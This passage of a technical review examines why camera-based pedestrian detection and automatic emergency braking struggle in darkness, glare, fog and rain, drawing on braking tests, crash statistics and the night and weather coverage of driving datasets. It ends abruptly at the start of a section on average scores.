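**Sun glare.** A low sun turns part of the image white. Its light also bounces between the lens surfaces and scatters from scratches and grime on the windscreen, spreading a veil of light over the rest of the image. If a cyclist is half as bright as the road behind, a veil four times as bright as the road reduces the difference in brightness between them from 50% to 10%. Software can subtract an even veil, but the shot noise of the extra light remains. With the sun ahead, the camera also sees the cyclist's shaded side. The Japanese framework rates the effect of backlight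 from the sun or oncoming headlamps as medium, and the effects of reflections inside the lens and of the dashboard in the windscreen as great. A driver can cause a dashboard reflection by leaving a white sheet of paper there.

**Fog.** Droplets scatter light from the object out of the camera's line of sight and scatter other light into it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association uses Koschmieder's law for this, a standard model of vision through haze:

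L = L₀ · e^(−kd) + L_f · (1 − e^(−kd))

L is the luminance that reaches the camera, L₀ the object's own luminance, L_f that of the fog, d the distance and k the density of the fog, or more exactly the rate at which it weakens light. As the distance grows, the object fades into the colour of the fog. Its contrast with the background falls exponentially:

C = C₀ · e^(−kd)

C₀ is the contrast in clear air. Visibility is the distance at which 5% or 2% of that contrast remains, depending on the convention, which gives 2.996/k or 3.912/k. The convention matters in test specifications because "100 metres of visibility" describes a fog about 30% denser under the 2% rule than under the 5% rule.

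In fog with 100 metres of visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, a pedestrian keeps 55% of that contrast at 20 metres and 30% at 40 metres. A longer exposure does not restore the contrast because it brightens the fog and the pedestrian by the same factor. By day, software can still stretch the contrast that remains. If the background yields 10,000 electrons per pixel and the pedestrian is half as bright in clear air, the difference between them at 100 metres is 250 electrons, against shot noise of about 100. At night, with a background of 25 electrons per pixel, the same contrast amounts to less than one electron.

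Headlamp light passes through fog twice, on its way to an object and back. At 40 metres, only 9% of the light that would return in clear air reaches the camera, and the droplets in between scatter other light into the lens. Lamps on other vehicles may remain visible, but each is surrounded by a glow. Fog also blurs outlines, which the model represents less well because the association found no equations for this effect and used the same quantities as for contrast.

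**Rain.** Falling rain reduces contrast in a similar way to fog. Drops on the glass also bend light like small lenses, which shifts or smears parts of the image. A wiper clears the drops only until new ones land, and its blade crosses the picture. Cameras outside the wiped area don't get even this brief clearing. Water on the road acts as a mirror, producing false images of lamps. At night, it also reflects much of the car's own headlamp light forwards, so the road surface looks darker.

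**Airborne dust.** Dust scatters and absorbs light much as fog does, but often in a small cloud that changes quickly. The framework distinguishes particles that fill the whole view from those that surround an object or hang over the lane. Average visibility for the area is of little use when the cloud is local. Dust raised by a truck on a dry dirt road may completely hide a pedestrian until it thins, even if visibility is excellent everywhere else.

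Dirt on the glass, such as mud, snow or an insect, blocks the same part of every frame. It is too close for the lens to focus on, so it usually appears as a soft smudge. While the car moves, the scene moves past the smudge, which makes dirt easier to recognise than fog. But the direction from the car to a pedestrian on a collision course hardly changes, so the smudge can hide them for seconds.

### A catalogue built from physics

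The Japanese framework collects such conditions in large tables. Each row is a possible cause in the vehicle and its sensor, the surroundings or the object. Each column is a physical or computational mechanism, such as refraction, motion blur, overexposure or low contrast. The entries mark the effect as small, medium or great. If several causes act through the same mechanism, engineers may test one in place of the others, provided the test is at least as severe as anything in the system's operational design domain.

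The columns also help engineers choose which disturbances to test together. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association recommends combining two disturbances only when their mechanisms could amplify each other. Darkness and motion are such a pair because, according to the tables, blur gets worse in darker scenes, as it would if the camera lengthens its exposure. Engineers can skip most other pairs, which keeps the number of tests manageable. However, they could miss an important combination if they wrongly judge that two mechanisms do not interact.

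Despite its size, the catalogue covers low light incompletely. It rates both dark surroundings and clothing that resembles the background as having a great effect. But it develops detailed models and test scenarios for only three camera mechanisms (blocked views, contrast loss from particles in the air, and overexposure), and not for underexposure or noise. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) classifies camera disturbances by whether they change the brightness of pixels or their position. Its list includes low illumination, but only as present or absent. The photon counts above suggest that this is too coarse, since a network can extract much more from a pixel with 100 electrons than from one with 10, though both are dark.

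### Radar, lidar and thermal cameras

Radar and lidar emit their own radiation, so darkness itself does not affect them. Radar also works well when there are particles in the air. The Japanese tables rate the effect of fog and airborne sand on radar as small and that of heavy rain as medium, but they rate the effect of fog, rain and sand on lidar as great. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman long before she appeared in the camera video.

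Thermal cameras record the heat that people give off and need no visible light. In clear-weather tests by the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), thermal imaging was the only system that revealed dark-clothed pedestrians and cyclists significantly farther away than halogen low beams did. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025) notes that infrared cameras and lidar depend less on lighting than colour cameras do.

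Each of these sensors has its own weaknesses. Dark clothes can reflect too little laser light for lidar to detect, and dirt on the lidar's window greatly impairs it. A pedestrian reflects radar weakly, so a stronger echo from a metal pole just behind can hide them, day or night.

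## How detectors and braking systems perform at night

A detector can miss a pedestrian in the dark because the image contains too little information to reveal her, which calls for more light or a better sensor. It can also miss her because its developers trained it on too few night images, which calls for more of them. An engineer who mistakes the first problem for the second may spend months collecting night images that contain too little information for the detector to learn from.

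### Lost information or unfamiliar images

The most direct way to tell whether a network misses objects at night because the images lack information or because it wasn't trained on such images is to train it on night images and test it again. If its miss rate falls to the daytime level, the images contained enough information. If the rate stays high, the cause is less clear, because the network might still improve with more examples or a different design.

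Another test is to leave the network unchanged and use software to brighten the images and suppress their noise. This adds no light, so if the network then detects more objects, the original frames probably contained traces of them. Switching on the high beams is a poorer test because it both gives the sensor more light and makes the scene look more like the daytime images in the training set, so an improvement could come from either change.

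Older datasets made such comparisons difficult because their night scenes had no matching daytime images, or had ones aligned only to within metres. For *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) programmed a car to follow the same routes by day and by night on a closed test field at Chang'an University. They then matched the images to within a few centimetres, producing 9,538 day-night pairs with boxes drawn around the cars.

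A version of the detector YOLOv11 trained on a large collection of everyday photographs scored an average precision (AP) of 0.316 on the night images. AP combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds into one number between 0 and 1. A second version, with further training on daytime images from the test field, scored only 0.166. Both versions received the same night images, so missing information cannot explain why the second did worse. The extra daytime training evidently made it less able to use what the images contained.

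The second version's score then rose from 0.166 to 0.550 when the images first passed through SNR-Aware, a program trained to turn the night images into their daytime partners. The program may have recovered the cars from the noise, which would mean that the dark images still held much of what the detector needed. But it may instead have learned where cars belong, because a test image could show almost the same view as a training image. Wang and colleagues had split each recorded drive at random into training and test images, and the other cars on the field were parked in set positions.

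Results on unfamiliar roads support this suspicion. On night scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in real traffic, the same method raised the AP of a camera-only 3D detector only from 0.134 to 0.148. The gain may be small partly because the researchers processed just one of the six camera views. A model that also used radar scored 0.435 on the unprocessed scenes. The two models differ in other ways too, but the gap between them is far larger than any gain from the image processing.

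A better-looking image does not always improve detection either. Five of the six enhancement methods the researchers tried lowered the first detector's score. One of them, LLFormer, made the night images much more similar to their daytime counterparts by a standard measure, but AP fell from 0.316 to 0.161.

The experiment shows that unfamiliar images cause some of the errors at night, but not how many. Wang and colleagues did not train a detector on their night images, which would have been a more direct test. They also report no daytime scores, so the size of the original gap between day and night performance is unknown.

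### How much noise a driving model tolerates

In some newer driving systems, a single network turns camera images into a path for the car, without a separate object list. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one such model, Alpamayo R1, in *When and How Severely*. The model has 10 billion parameters and also writes a short explanation of each decision. They took 1,996 clips of real driving and degraded each in eight ways: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, one darkening and one brightening.

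The noise level σ is the typical size of the random change to each pixel. The researchers tested levels of 10, 30, 50 and 70, and measured the average distance between the path the model planned and the path the car took. They called a noise level tolerable if this error stayed within 15% of its value without noise. Over all clips, the highest tolerable level was 50, but it differed between manoeuvres.

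| Manoeuvre | Clips | Error without noise | Highest tolerable σ | Share of severe changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving right around an obstacle | 7 | 1.94 m | 30 | 13.6% |
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 1.31 m | 50 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 50 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 70 | 6.8% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 70 | 11.8% |
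| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 70 | 8.8% |

The last column shows how often the planned path also shifted by an especially large amount when the degraded images changed the model's written explanation.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that the precision a manoeuvre demands matters more than the complexity of the scene. A traffic light has high contrast and remains recognisable in a noisy image, whereas squeezing past a parked car requires locating the lane edge to within centimetres. The severity of errors follows a different pattern. Noisy images tend to make a model drift a little when it is keeping in lane. At a stop signal it rarely goes wrong, but if it drives on instead of stopping, its whole path changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a description of the operational design domain should state, for each scenario, how much noise the system tolerates and how badly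 it fails beyond that level.

The severity figures support this better than the thresholds do. The overall limit of 50 was close to being 70. On the clips with a labelled manoeuvre, the average error at σ = 70 was 2.214 metres, five millimetres more than the 2.209 allowed. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their clips, the limits for stop signals and intersections were at the highest level in only 56% and 58% of the samples, respectively. The 15% rule also allows more error where the model was already inaccurate, about 47 centimetres for right turns compared with 20 for keeping in lane. The limit of 30 for moving around an obstacle is based on seven clips and is only tentative.

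Artificial noise also approximates night conditions only roughly. Darkening a daytime clip with software does not reproduce how noise in a real dark image depends on the light each pixel received, or how the positions of lamps and shadows differ from those in daytime.

### Braking tests in the dark

Track tests measure whether the complete system, from headlamps to brakes, stops the car. They cannot show why a car failed to stop.

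IIHS began rating pedestrian AEB at night because about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen then. In the first round, described in IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022), only 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, "superior", and 7 earned the next one, "advanced". In daytime tests, 19 of the same 23 had earned one of these two ratings. With high beams on, most of the "advanced" vehicles avoided a crossing dummy, but they struggled with low beams. Three Volkswagen models detected pedestrians by radar alone, so IIHS used their daytime results.

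*Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* (Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. On average, the systems responded later and slowed the car less at night with low beams than by day or with high beams. The analysis excluded runs in which the system did not brake at all, so it understates the problem if such runs were more common in the dark.

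The American Automobile Association (AAA) has measured how much the systems have improved. In 2019 it tested four models at night, and none braked or gave a warning. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) repeated the test with 2024 and 2025 versions of the same models. Each car approached at 40 km/h with low beams on an unlit track while an adult dummy crossed at walking pace. If a warning sounded, the test driver released the accelerator but did not brake. The table gives the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

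| Model | Night, 2019 | Night, 2025 | Day, 2025 | Night, 2025, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| **Total** | **0 of 16** | **12 of 20** | **18 of 20** | **13 of 20** |

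When the dummy wore ordinary clothing, the cars went from avoiding no night impacts to avoiding 60% of them. The improvement is large even for so few runs, but it varied widely between cars. The Camry did as well at night as by day, while the Malibu still hit the dummy in four runs out of five.

The warning distances suggest that the Accord reacted too late at night. By day it warned 17 to 18 metres before the dummy in every run. At night it warned at 7 to 11 metres in three runs and gave no warning in the other two. With the hardest braking AAA recorded in these runs, a car needs a little over 6 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The Accord stopped with more than a metre to spare when it began braking at about 9 or 10 metres, but hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h when it began at 6 metres. The Camry warned at about 22 metres both by day and at night.

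The Tesla performed oddly by day, giving a warning in all five runs but never braking automatically. In three runs, it avoided the dummy because its electric motor slowed the car after the driver released the accelerator. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The day and night totals therefore understate the effect of darkness on the other three cars, which avoided the dummy in all 15 daytime runs and in 8 of 15 at night.

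### When clothing and street lighting interact

People who walk or work on dark roads are often told to wear something reflective. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested for IIHS whether reflective clothing or street lighting helps a braking system.

They used three small SUVs from model year 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had at least one forward camera, and two also had radar. Each vehicle drove at 40 km/h towards a crosswalk while an adult mannequin crossed from the near or the far side. The mannequin wore one of four outfits:

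- black clothing
- black clothing with a highly reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips, 3 centimetres wide, on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The strips trace the movement of arms and legs, which helps human drivers recognise a person. The crosswalk lighting was 0, 10 or 20 lux; the US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux. The researchers tested every combination with low beams, and also tested black clothing with high beams on the unlit road. They ran each test up to three times but stopped early if the outcome was clear.

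The vehicles hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 runs. The CR-V hit it in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of 59 and the Forester in 2% of 53 (one collision). IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) breaks the results down by outfit and lighting. These are the average speed reductions before impact with low beams, where anything less than 100% means the vehicle hit the mannequin at least once.

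| Vehicle | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Forester stopped in every run except one with reflective strips at 10 lux, in which it slowed by 82%. On the unlit road with black clothing, high beams increased the speed reduction from 0% to 40% for the CR-V and from 30% to 68% for the CX-5.

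The effect of each condition depended on the others. For the CR-V, changing from black to white clothing made no difference on the unlit road, and adding 10 lux of lighting made little difference when the clothing was black. Together, white clothing and 10 lux took the reduction to 95%. An engineer who started with black clothing on an unlit road and changed one thing at a time would have concluded that neither change helped much. For the CX-5, the jacket did better than black clothing on the unlit road but worse at 20 lux. "Darkness" or "dark clothing" would therefore be a poor description of the triggering condition for these vehicles.

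Most troubling, neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for a mannequin wearing reflective strips, whatever the lighting, but at 20 lux the CX-5 cut its speed by 84% for the same black clothing without strips. The strips added light, so low light can hardly be the reason. The CX-5 did respond to the jacket, a much larger reflector, which makes it less likely that glare from the strips hid the rest of the body. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered separate bright pieces instead of a whole person. The failure would then be due to unfamiliar appearance, although nobody outside the manufacturers can check this without access to the networks.

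Road workers usually wear strips on bright fluorescent cloth, not on black, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether this would make a difference. AAA tested high-visibility clothing of that kind, and the results varied by car. At night, the Malibu avoided the dummy in fluorescent clothing more often than in ordinary clothing, and the Camry avoided it every time in either outfit. The Accord responded in three of five runs with ordinary clothing but in none with fluorescent clothing. This could be chance, because even if the clothing made no difference to the Accord, all three responses would fall in the ordinary-clothing runs about one time in twelve. By day, the Accord stopped for the same fluorescent clothing in every run. The total for all four cars barely changed, from 12 runs to 13, so an average would not show the Accord's failure at night.

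The IIHS experiment was small. Each figure in the table averages six runs at most, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, so the CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% under brighter lighting may be due to chance. Three vehicles are also too few to represent the market. Two of them had radar, so the results do not describe cameras alone. Radar did not ensure that a vehicle avoided the mannequin, since at least one of the two vehicles that kept hitting it must have had radar.

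A good rating in IIHS's standard night test did not guarantee good performance with other clothing. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in that test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that a standard mannequin may encourage manufacturers to design for it, and recommend that testers vary its clothing.

### What happens in real crashes

Researchers cannot count the crashes that a braking system prevented, so they compare vehicles with and without it. One method uses a second type of crash as a yardstick for how much the vehicles are on the road. Being hit from behind is a common choice, because pedestrian AEB should have no influence on it. If P is the number of pedestrian crashes and C the number of these control crashes, then

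effectiveness = 1 − (P/C with the system) / (P/C without it)

Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, used this method and also compared crash rates per insured vehicle. Vehicles with the system had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, depending on the method, and 29% to 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. But Cicchino found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

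That last finding rests on less data than the headline figure. The study covered nearly 1,500 crashes, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*. Automotive Fleet's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems fail to reduce crashes after dark* reports that lighting details were available for only about 650 of them, and a fraction of those happened on unlit roads. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

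PARTS, a partnership between car makers and the US road safety agency, has since published much larger studies that link crash reports to each vehicle's equipment. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) reports a reduction in injury crashes of only 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). This may differ from Cicchino's figure partly because PARTS counted crashes with cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs as well as pedestrians. PARTS also corrected for newer vehicles having fewer crashes anyway. The benefit did not vary significantly with driving conditions, but PARTS notes that its sample may have been too small to detect such a change.

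PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examined 7,447 of these crashes by lighting and other conditions. Its figures allow a rough check of the claim about unlit roads. If pedestrian AEB had no effect and the vehicles were otherwise alike, equipped vehicles would make up the same share of these crashes as of the control crashes, so the ratio of the two shares would be 1.

| Lighting | Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Share of vehicles with pedestrian AEB | Share in control crashes | Ratio |
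|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 4,161 | 26.5% | 32.4% | 0.82 |
| Dawn or dusk | 372 | 24.5% | 30.9% | 0.79 |
| Dark, with street lighting | 2,056 | 23.9% | 32.0% | 0.75 |
| Dark, without street lighting | 804 | 22.4% | 28.9% | 0.78 |

These ratios exaggerate the benefit because they do not correct for vehicle age or any other factor. But if the systems worked by day and failed on unlit roads, the ratio should be closer to 1 on unlit roads than in daylight, and it is not. In its own analysis, PARTS also found that lighting made no significant difference to the share of equipped vehicles (p = 0.167), but it estimates that a difference of the observed size would have needed about 10,900 crashes to be significant.

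The crash data therefore do not establish whether pedestrian AEB works on unlit roads. Cicchino's result agrees with the track tests, in which many systems did poorly with low beams, but it comes from few crashes and from vehicles that are now several years old. The PARTS data cover many more crashes, but they record only which systems a vehicle had when it left the factory, not whether those systems were switched on.

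## What it means for a condition to be underrepresented

Crash records include too few cases on unlit roads to show whether pedestrian AEB works there, and image datasets have a similar shortage of night scenes. Engineers often call such conditions underrepresented, but the word needs a yardstick. At least three are in use:

- Share of driving: the condition makes up less of the dataset than of the time or distance that vehicles drive.
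- Share of harm: it makes up less of the dataset than of the deaths or injuries on the road.
- Needs of a claim: the dataset has too few independent examples to support what the engineers want to claim about the condition.

### Night driving by each yardstick

In 2017, US drivers covered about 20% of their miles between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and 22% of pedestrian trips took place during those hours, according to the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025). Clock hours only approximate darkness, since 7 p.m. is light in June and 5 p.m. may be dark in December.

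The share of pedestrian deaths that occur in the dark is far higher. NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet from the US road safety agency, reports that 76% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred in the dark, 20% in daylight and 2% each at dawn and dusk. Together, the two sources suggest more than ten times as many pedestrian deaths per mile at night as by day. The comparison is rough because they define night differently and cover different years. Alcohol and tiredness probably add to the effect of darkness.

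Suppose a developer has a test set of 1,000 separate recordings of pedestrians, 200 of them at night.

| Yardstick | Night recordings needed | Are 200 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving (20%) | 200 | Yes |
| Share of harm (76%) | 760 | No |
| Claim that the system fails in fewer than 1% of night cases | About 300 without a single failure, for 95% confidence | No |

A dataset that includes each condition in proportion to its share of driving is the right choice for estimating how often a system errs overall, but those proportions are a poor guide to which conditions are most dangerous.

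The share of harm also has weaknesses. It differs between countries. Badger, Blatt and Katz (2023), in *Why Are So Many American Pedestrians Dying at Night?*, report that a much lower share of pedestrian deaths happens at night in Canada and Australia than in the United States. It also changes over time. The US share rose from 71% in 2010 to 76% in 2020, according to the National Academies. Finally, it mostly reflects the mistakes of human drivers, while a car with lidar might cope well with darkness but badly with fog.

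Whether a dataset can support a claim about a condition depends on the number of examples of that condition, not their share of the dataset. In the invented test set, 200 night recordings are too few whether the developer adds 800 daytime recordings or none. A condition that makes up only 0.1% of a very large dataset may still have enough examples.

### What four public datasets contain

Researchers train and test many perception networks on a few public datasets. nuScenes contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019). Waymo Open has 1,000 scenes across its training and validation sets, and *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) counts them by time of day. BDD100K contains 100,000 videos from drivers' dashcams (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The largest part of the Zenseact Open Dataset consists of 100,000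 images selected from two years of driving (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023).

The night and rain figures for nuScenes and the time-of-day figures for Waymo Open come from these papers. The other shares come from a comparison in *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Recorded in | Night | Dawn or dusk | Rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 11.6% | None listed | 19.4% | None listed | None listed |
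| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 10.2% | 9.2% | 0.6% | None listed | None listed |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | 40.4% | 7.2% | 6.9% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Zenseact | 14 European countries | 19.0% | 3.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

nuScenes and Waymo Open have too little night data compared with the share of US driving that happens at night, Zenseact has about the right amount, and BDD100K has plenty. In all four datasets, the share of night data is well below the share of harm from US driving that occurs at night.

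These percentages are less exact than they look. Yu and colleagues say BDD100K has approximately equal numbers of day and night videos, but the split is 53% to 40%. Tu and colleagues' weather shares for BDD100K add up to only 81%, so many images may lack a usable weather label. Waymo recorded about half of its scenes in San Francisco, a city known for fog, so the absence of fog in the table probably has more to do with the labels than with the weather.

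The comparison has no column for glare because it sorts images only by weather and time of day. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026) estimated how often glare occurs by searching 1,000 Zenseact images for very bright pixels and high contrast, and found it in three.

A condition can make up a sizeable share of a dataset's frames and still provide little independent evidence. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) reports that 602 of the 6,019 annotated frames in the nuScenes validation set are at night. *See through the Dark* (2025) reports that these night frames come from only 15 scenes. Consecutive frames are half a second apart and show the same people from nearly the same place, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next. For rain by day, the set has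 968 frames from 24 of its 150 scenes.

Patel and Jung tried to show that a lidar-based car detector kept its share of wrong detections below 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%. Counting each recorded sequence once, they found too few in both nuScenes and the older KITTI dataset to show this for any of the three limits. The shortage of separate recordings is the same for a camera-based detector.

### Why some conditions stay rare

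Some conditions are underrepresented partly because of where and when fleets drive. Phoenix, a desert city, supplied 379 of the 1,000 Waymo scenes, which helps to explain why rain makes up only 0.6% of the dataset. A fleet in Singapore won't record snow. KITTI contains only daytime driving, while BDD100K, the only one of the four datasets in the table to come from ordinary drivers, has by far the most night driving, perhaps because paid test drivers keep more regular hours.

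People then choose which recordings to keep. Caesar and colleagues picked their scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving, looking for dense traffic, rare objects, dangerous situations, and variety in weather and lighting. The shares in the table therefore partly reflect these choices. Caesar and colleagues also note that their night scenes contain very few objects, so night probably accounts for an even smaller share of the pedestrians than of the frames.

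Annotators work more slowly and make more mistakes when they can barely see the objects in a dark image. Caesar and colleagues found poorly visible objects harder to annotate and considered lidar essential alongside the camera images. Waymo's annotators labelled camera images separately from lidar data, drawing boxes around whatever was visible in the images. A pedestrian completely hidden by darkness would therefore get no camera box, and if a detector missed her, the miss would not be recorded as an error. Testers could find the missing box by comparing the camera boxes with the lidar boxes, provided the lidar detected her.

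Some studies exclude images for good reasons, but in doing so remove some of those most likely to expose a weakness. *R-AGNO-RPN* (2020) evaluates a detector trained on KITTI and leaves out the night sequences of nuScenes because of lens flare and noise. This makes the comparison with a daytime dataset fair, but a night test should include flare and noise. Patel and Jung excluded night images so that differences in light would not affect their comparison of rain with clear weather. Hüger left out pedestrians whom the annotators had marked as unclear.

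A dataset's labels can be too coarse to find a condition. In nuScenes, "rain" means there were drops on the windscreen, whether or not rain was still falling. The label gives no intensity, and "clear" scenes can include wet roads. This may be why rain appears to have little effect in Caesar and colleagues' tests. One camera-based detector scored 10% lower on rain scenes than on the whole validation set and another scored 3% higher, but on night scenes they scored 55% and 58% lower. An engineer cannot tell from these results how the detectors perform in heavy rain.

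The label "night" has the same problem, since it covers both a bright shopping street and an unlit lane. Alibeigi and colleagues supply the height of the sun for each Zenseact image, which reliably separates day from night but does not account for street lamps.

Software can fill in missing labels, with mixed success. Hüger's study, which tests a way of choosing test frames by risk, identified night images by their low average brightness and many dark pixels. It found two in 1,000, although 19% of the Zenseact images were taken at night. The sample may have come from a mostly daytime part of the dataset, or the rule may have missed most of the night images, because a camera lengthens its exposure in the dark and can make a dark street look fairly bright. The sun's height when each image was taken would have been a better guide.

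Poor labels are common in other datasets too. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 datasets and found recurring problems with imbalanced distributions and inconsistent or insufficient annotations.

### How combinations empty the cells

Even a large night dataset thins out quickly once engineers divide it further. With five light levels, five kinds of weather, four types of clothing and four distances, the number of combinations, or cells, is

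5 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 400

Dividing each of the 400 cells by four road types would produce 1,600 cells. If 10,000 annotated pedestrians were spread evenly, each cell would contain 25 before that division and about six after it.

Real data are never spread evenly. Suppose the darkest light level accounts for 5% of pedestrians, fog for 1%, dark clothing for 25% and the longest distance for 25%. If these conditions were independent, their combination would account for

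0.05 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.00003

or about three pedestrians in 100,000. The true number could be higher, because fog often forms at night, or lower, because fewer people go for walks in it.

Combining just two conditions, rain and darkness, leaves few frames in the nuScenes validation set. *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation via Learning with Motion and Structure Priors* (2025) reports 1,088 rain frames in that set, and Patel and Jung count 968 rain frames in daylight. The other 120 must be both rainy and dark, which is about three scenes at roughly 40 frames each. *Robust Monocular Depth Estimation under Challenging Conditions* (2023) describes night rain as the most difficult of the dataset's conditions.

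Faults and wear in the camera multiply the number of cells again. Shahbeigi and colleagues divide camera disturbances into five groups, from manufacturing differences to the environment. Removing impossible combinations leaves 12 to 108 cells per group, and crossing all five groups would give about 81 million.

Engineers can leave some cells empty when several conditions act through the same mechanism, but they need evidence that the conditions do not interact in other ways. Clothing and street lighting did interact in the IIHS tests.

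### Rare in training or rare in testing

A network learns less about night if its training data contains few night images, and developers can't find out how much it has learned if the test data contains few. Adding night images to the training data does not solve the testing problem, and a developer with only a few has to decide how to divide them between training and testing.

The small ROAD dataset illustrates the conflict. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), only one of its 22 videos is snowy. The test set includes one video from each type of condition, so the training set has no snow, and that single test video reveals little about snow in general.

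Yu and colleagues measured the effect of rarity in training. They trained the same detector three times on 30,000 images from BDD100K, changing only the time of day at which the images were taken. The table gives the average precision (AP) on each kind of test image. "Not daytime" includes dawn and dusk.

| Training images | AP, daytime | AP, not daytime |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime only | 0.306 | 0.236 |
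| No daytime | 0.259 | 0.253 |
| Random mix | 0.295 | 0.260 |

Training on a random mix of images instead of daytime images raised the score in poor light by 0.024 and lowered the daytime score by 0.011. Unfamiliarity with poor light was therefore part of the problem, but probably not all of it, because even the detector trained without any daytime images scored 0.253 in poor light, well below the 0.306 that the detector trained on daytime images scored by day. Darker images may contain less information, though the scenes may also have differed in other ways. The detector was Faster R-CNN, an older design, and a current one might show a different gap.

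On the full validation set, the daytime detector and the mixed one scored within 0.01 of each other. Judged by that score alone, the choice of which one to put in the car would seem hardly to matter. Results on the official nuScenes test set can't be broken down by weather or lighting, because the set doesn't include that information.

### Synthetic night images

When real images of a condition are scarce, developers can make artificial ones, and a simulator gives them full control over the mix of conditions. *FogDrive* (2026) contains 666 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, exactly half of them at night. Each camera image comes in one clear and three foggy versions, so a developer can change the fog and keep everything else the same, which no road test can do. But choosing the share of night scenes does not determine what those scenes contain. 21% of the frames have no annotated vehicle,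 partly because the night scenes include lightly used roads.

The alternative is to turn real daytime images into night ones with a generative model. *UniDA3D* (2026) describes night, haze and rain versions of the whole nuScenes training set, with 28,130 samples for each condition. But it also tests its detector only on generated images, even though nuScenes includes real night scenes. The results therefore don't show how well the detector works on real night images.

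Other work does test on real images. *See through the Dark*, which predicts which parts of the space around a car are occupied, tests on real night scenes as well as artificially degraded images. This is a better design, although the real part consists of the same 15 scenes. *Synthetic-to-Real Self-supervised Robust Depth Estimation* trains a distance-estimating network on synthetic images and tests it on real ones, including 500 rainy and 500 foggy images from a dataset not used in training. It presents real scenes at night and in rain where the network succeeds and other methods fail. This is some evidence that training on synthetic images can help on real roads, but selected scenes don't show how much it helps, and estimating distance is a different task from detecting a pedestrian.

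The benefit of generated images is probably limited. A generative model learns what fog looks like from existing images, and only about one image in a thousand in BDD100K shows fog. Small objects are also harder for the model to learn to generate because, as Tu and colleagues found, they disappear early when noise is added to an image. Their remedy gives extra weight to vehicles during training, but a pedestrian 40 metres away is even smaller. Generated night images may also lack the noise of a real dark image, as daytime clips darkened by software do.

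Synthetic images must meet a higher standard for testing than for training, because a test on real images will reveal poor training data, while a poor synthetic test may produce a low miss rate that the developer wrongly trusts. Checking a synthetic test means comparing a detector's errors on synthetic and real images of the same condition. Synthetic data can therefore reduce the number of dark, wet streets that a fleet has to record, but some real recordings are still needed for this comparison.

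## Why a good average score does not show safety in rare conditions

A network that misses only 1.6% of the pedestrians in a large test set may still be dangerous on an unlit road. The argument for this has five premises:

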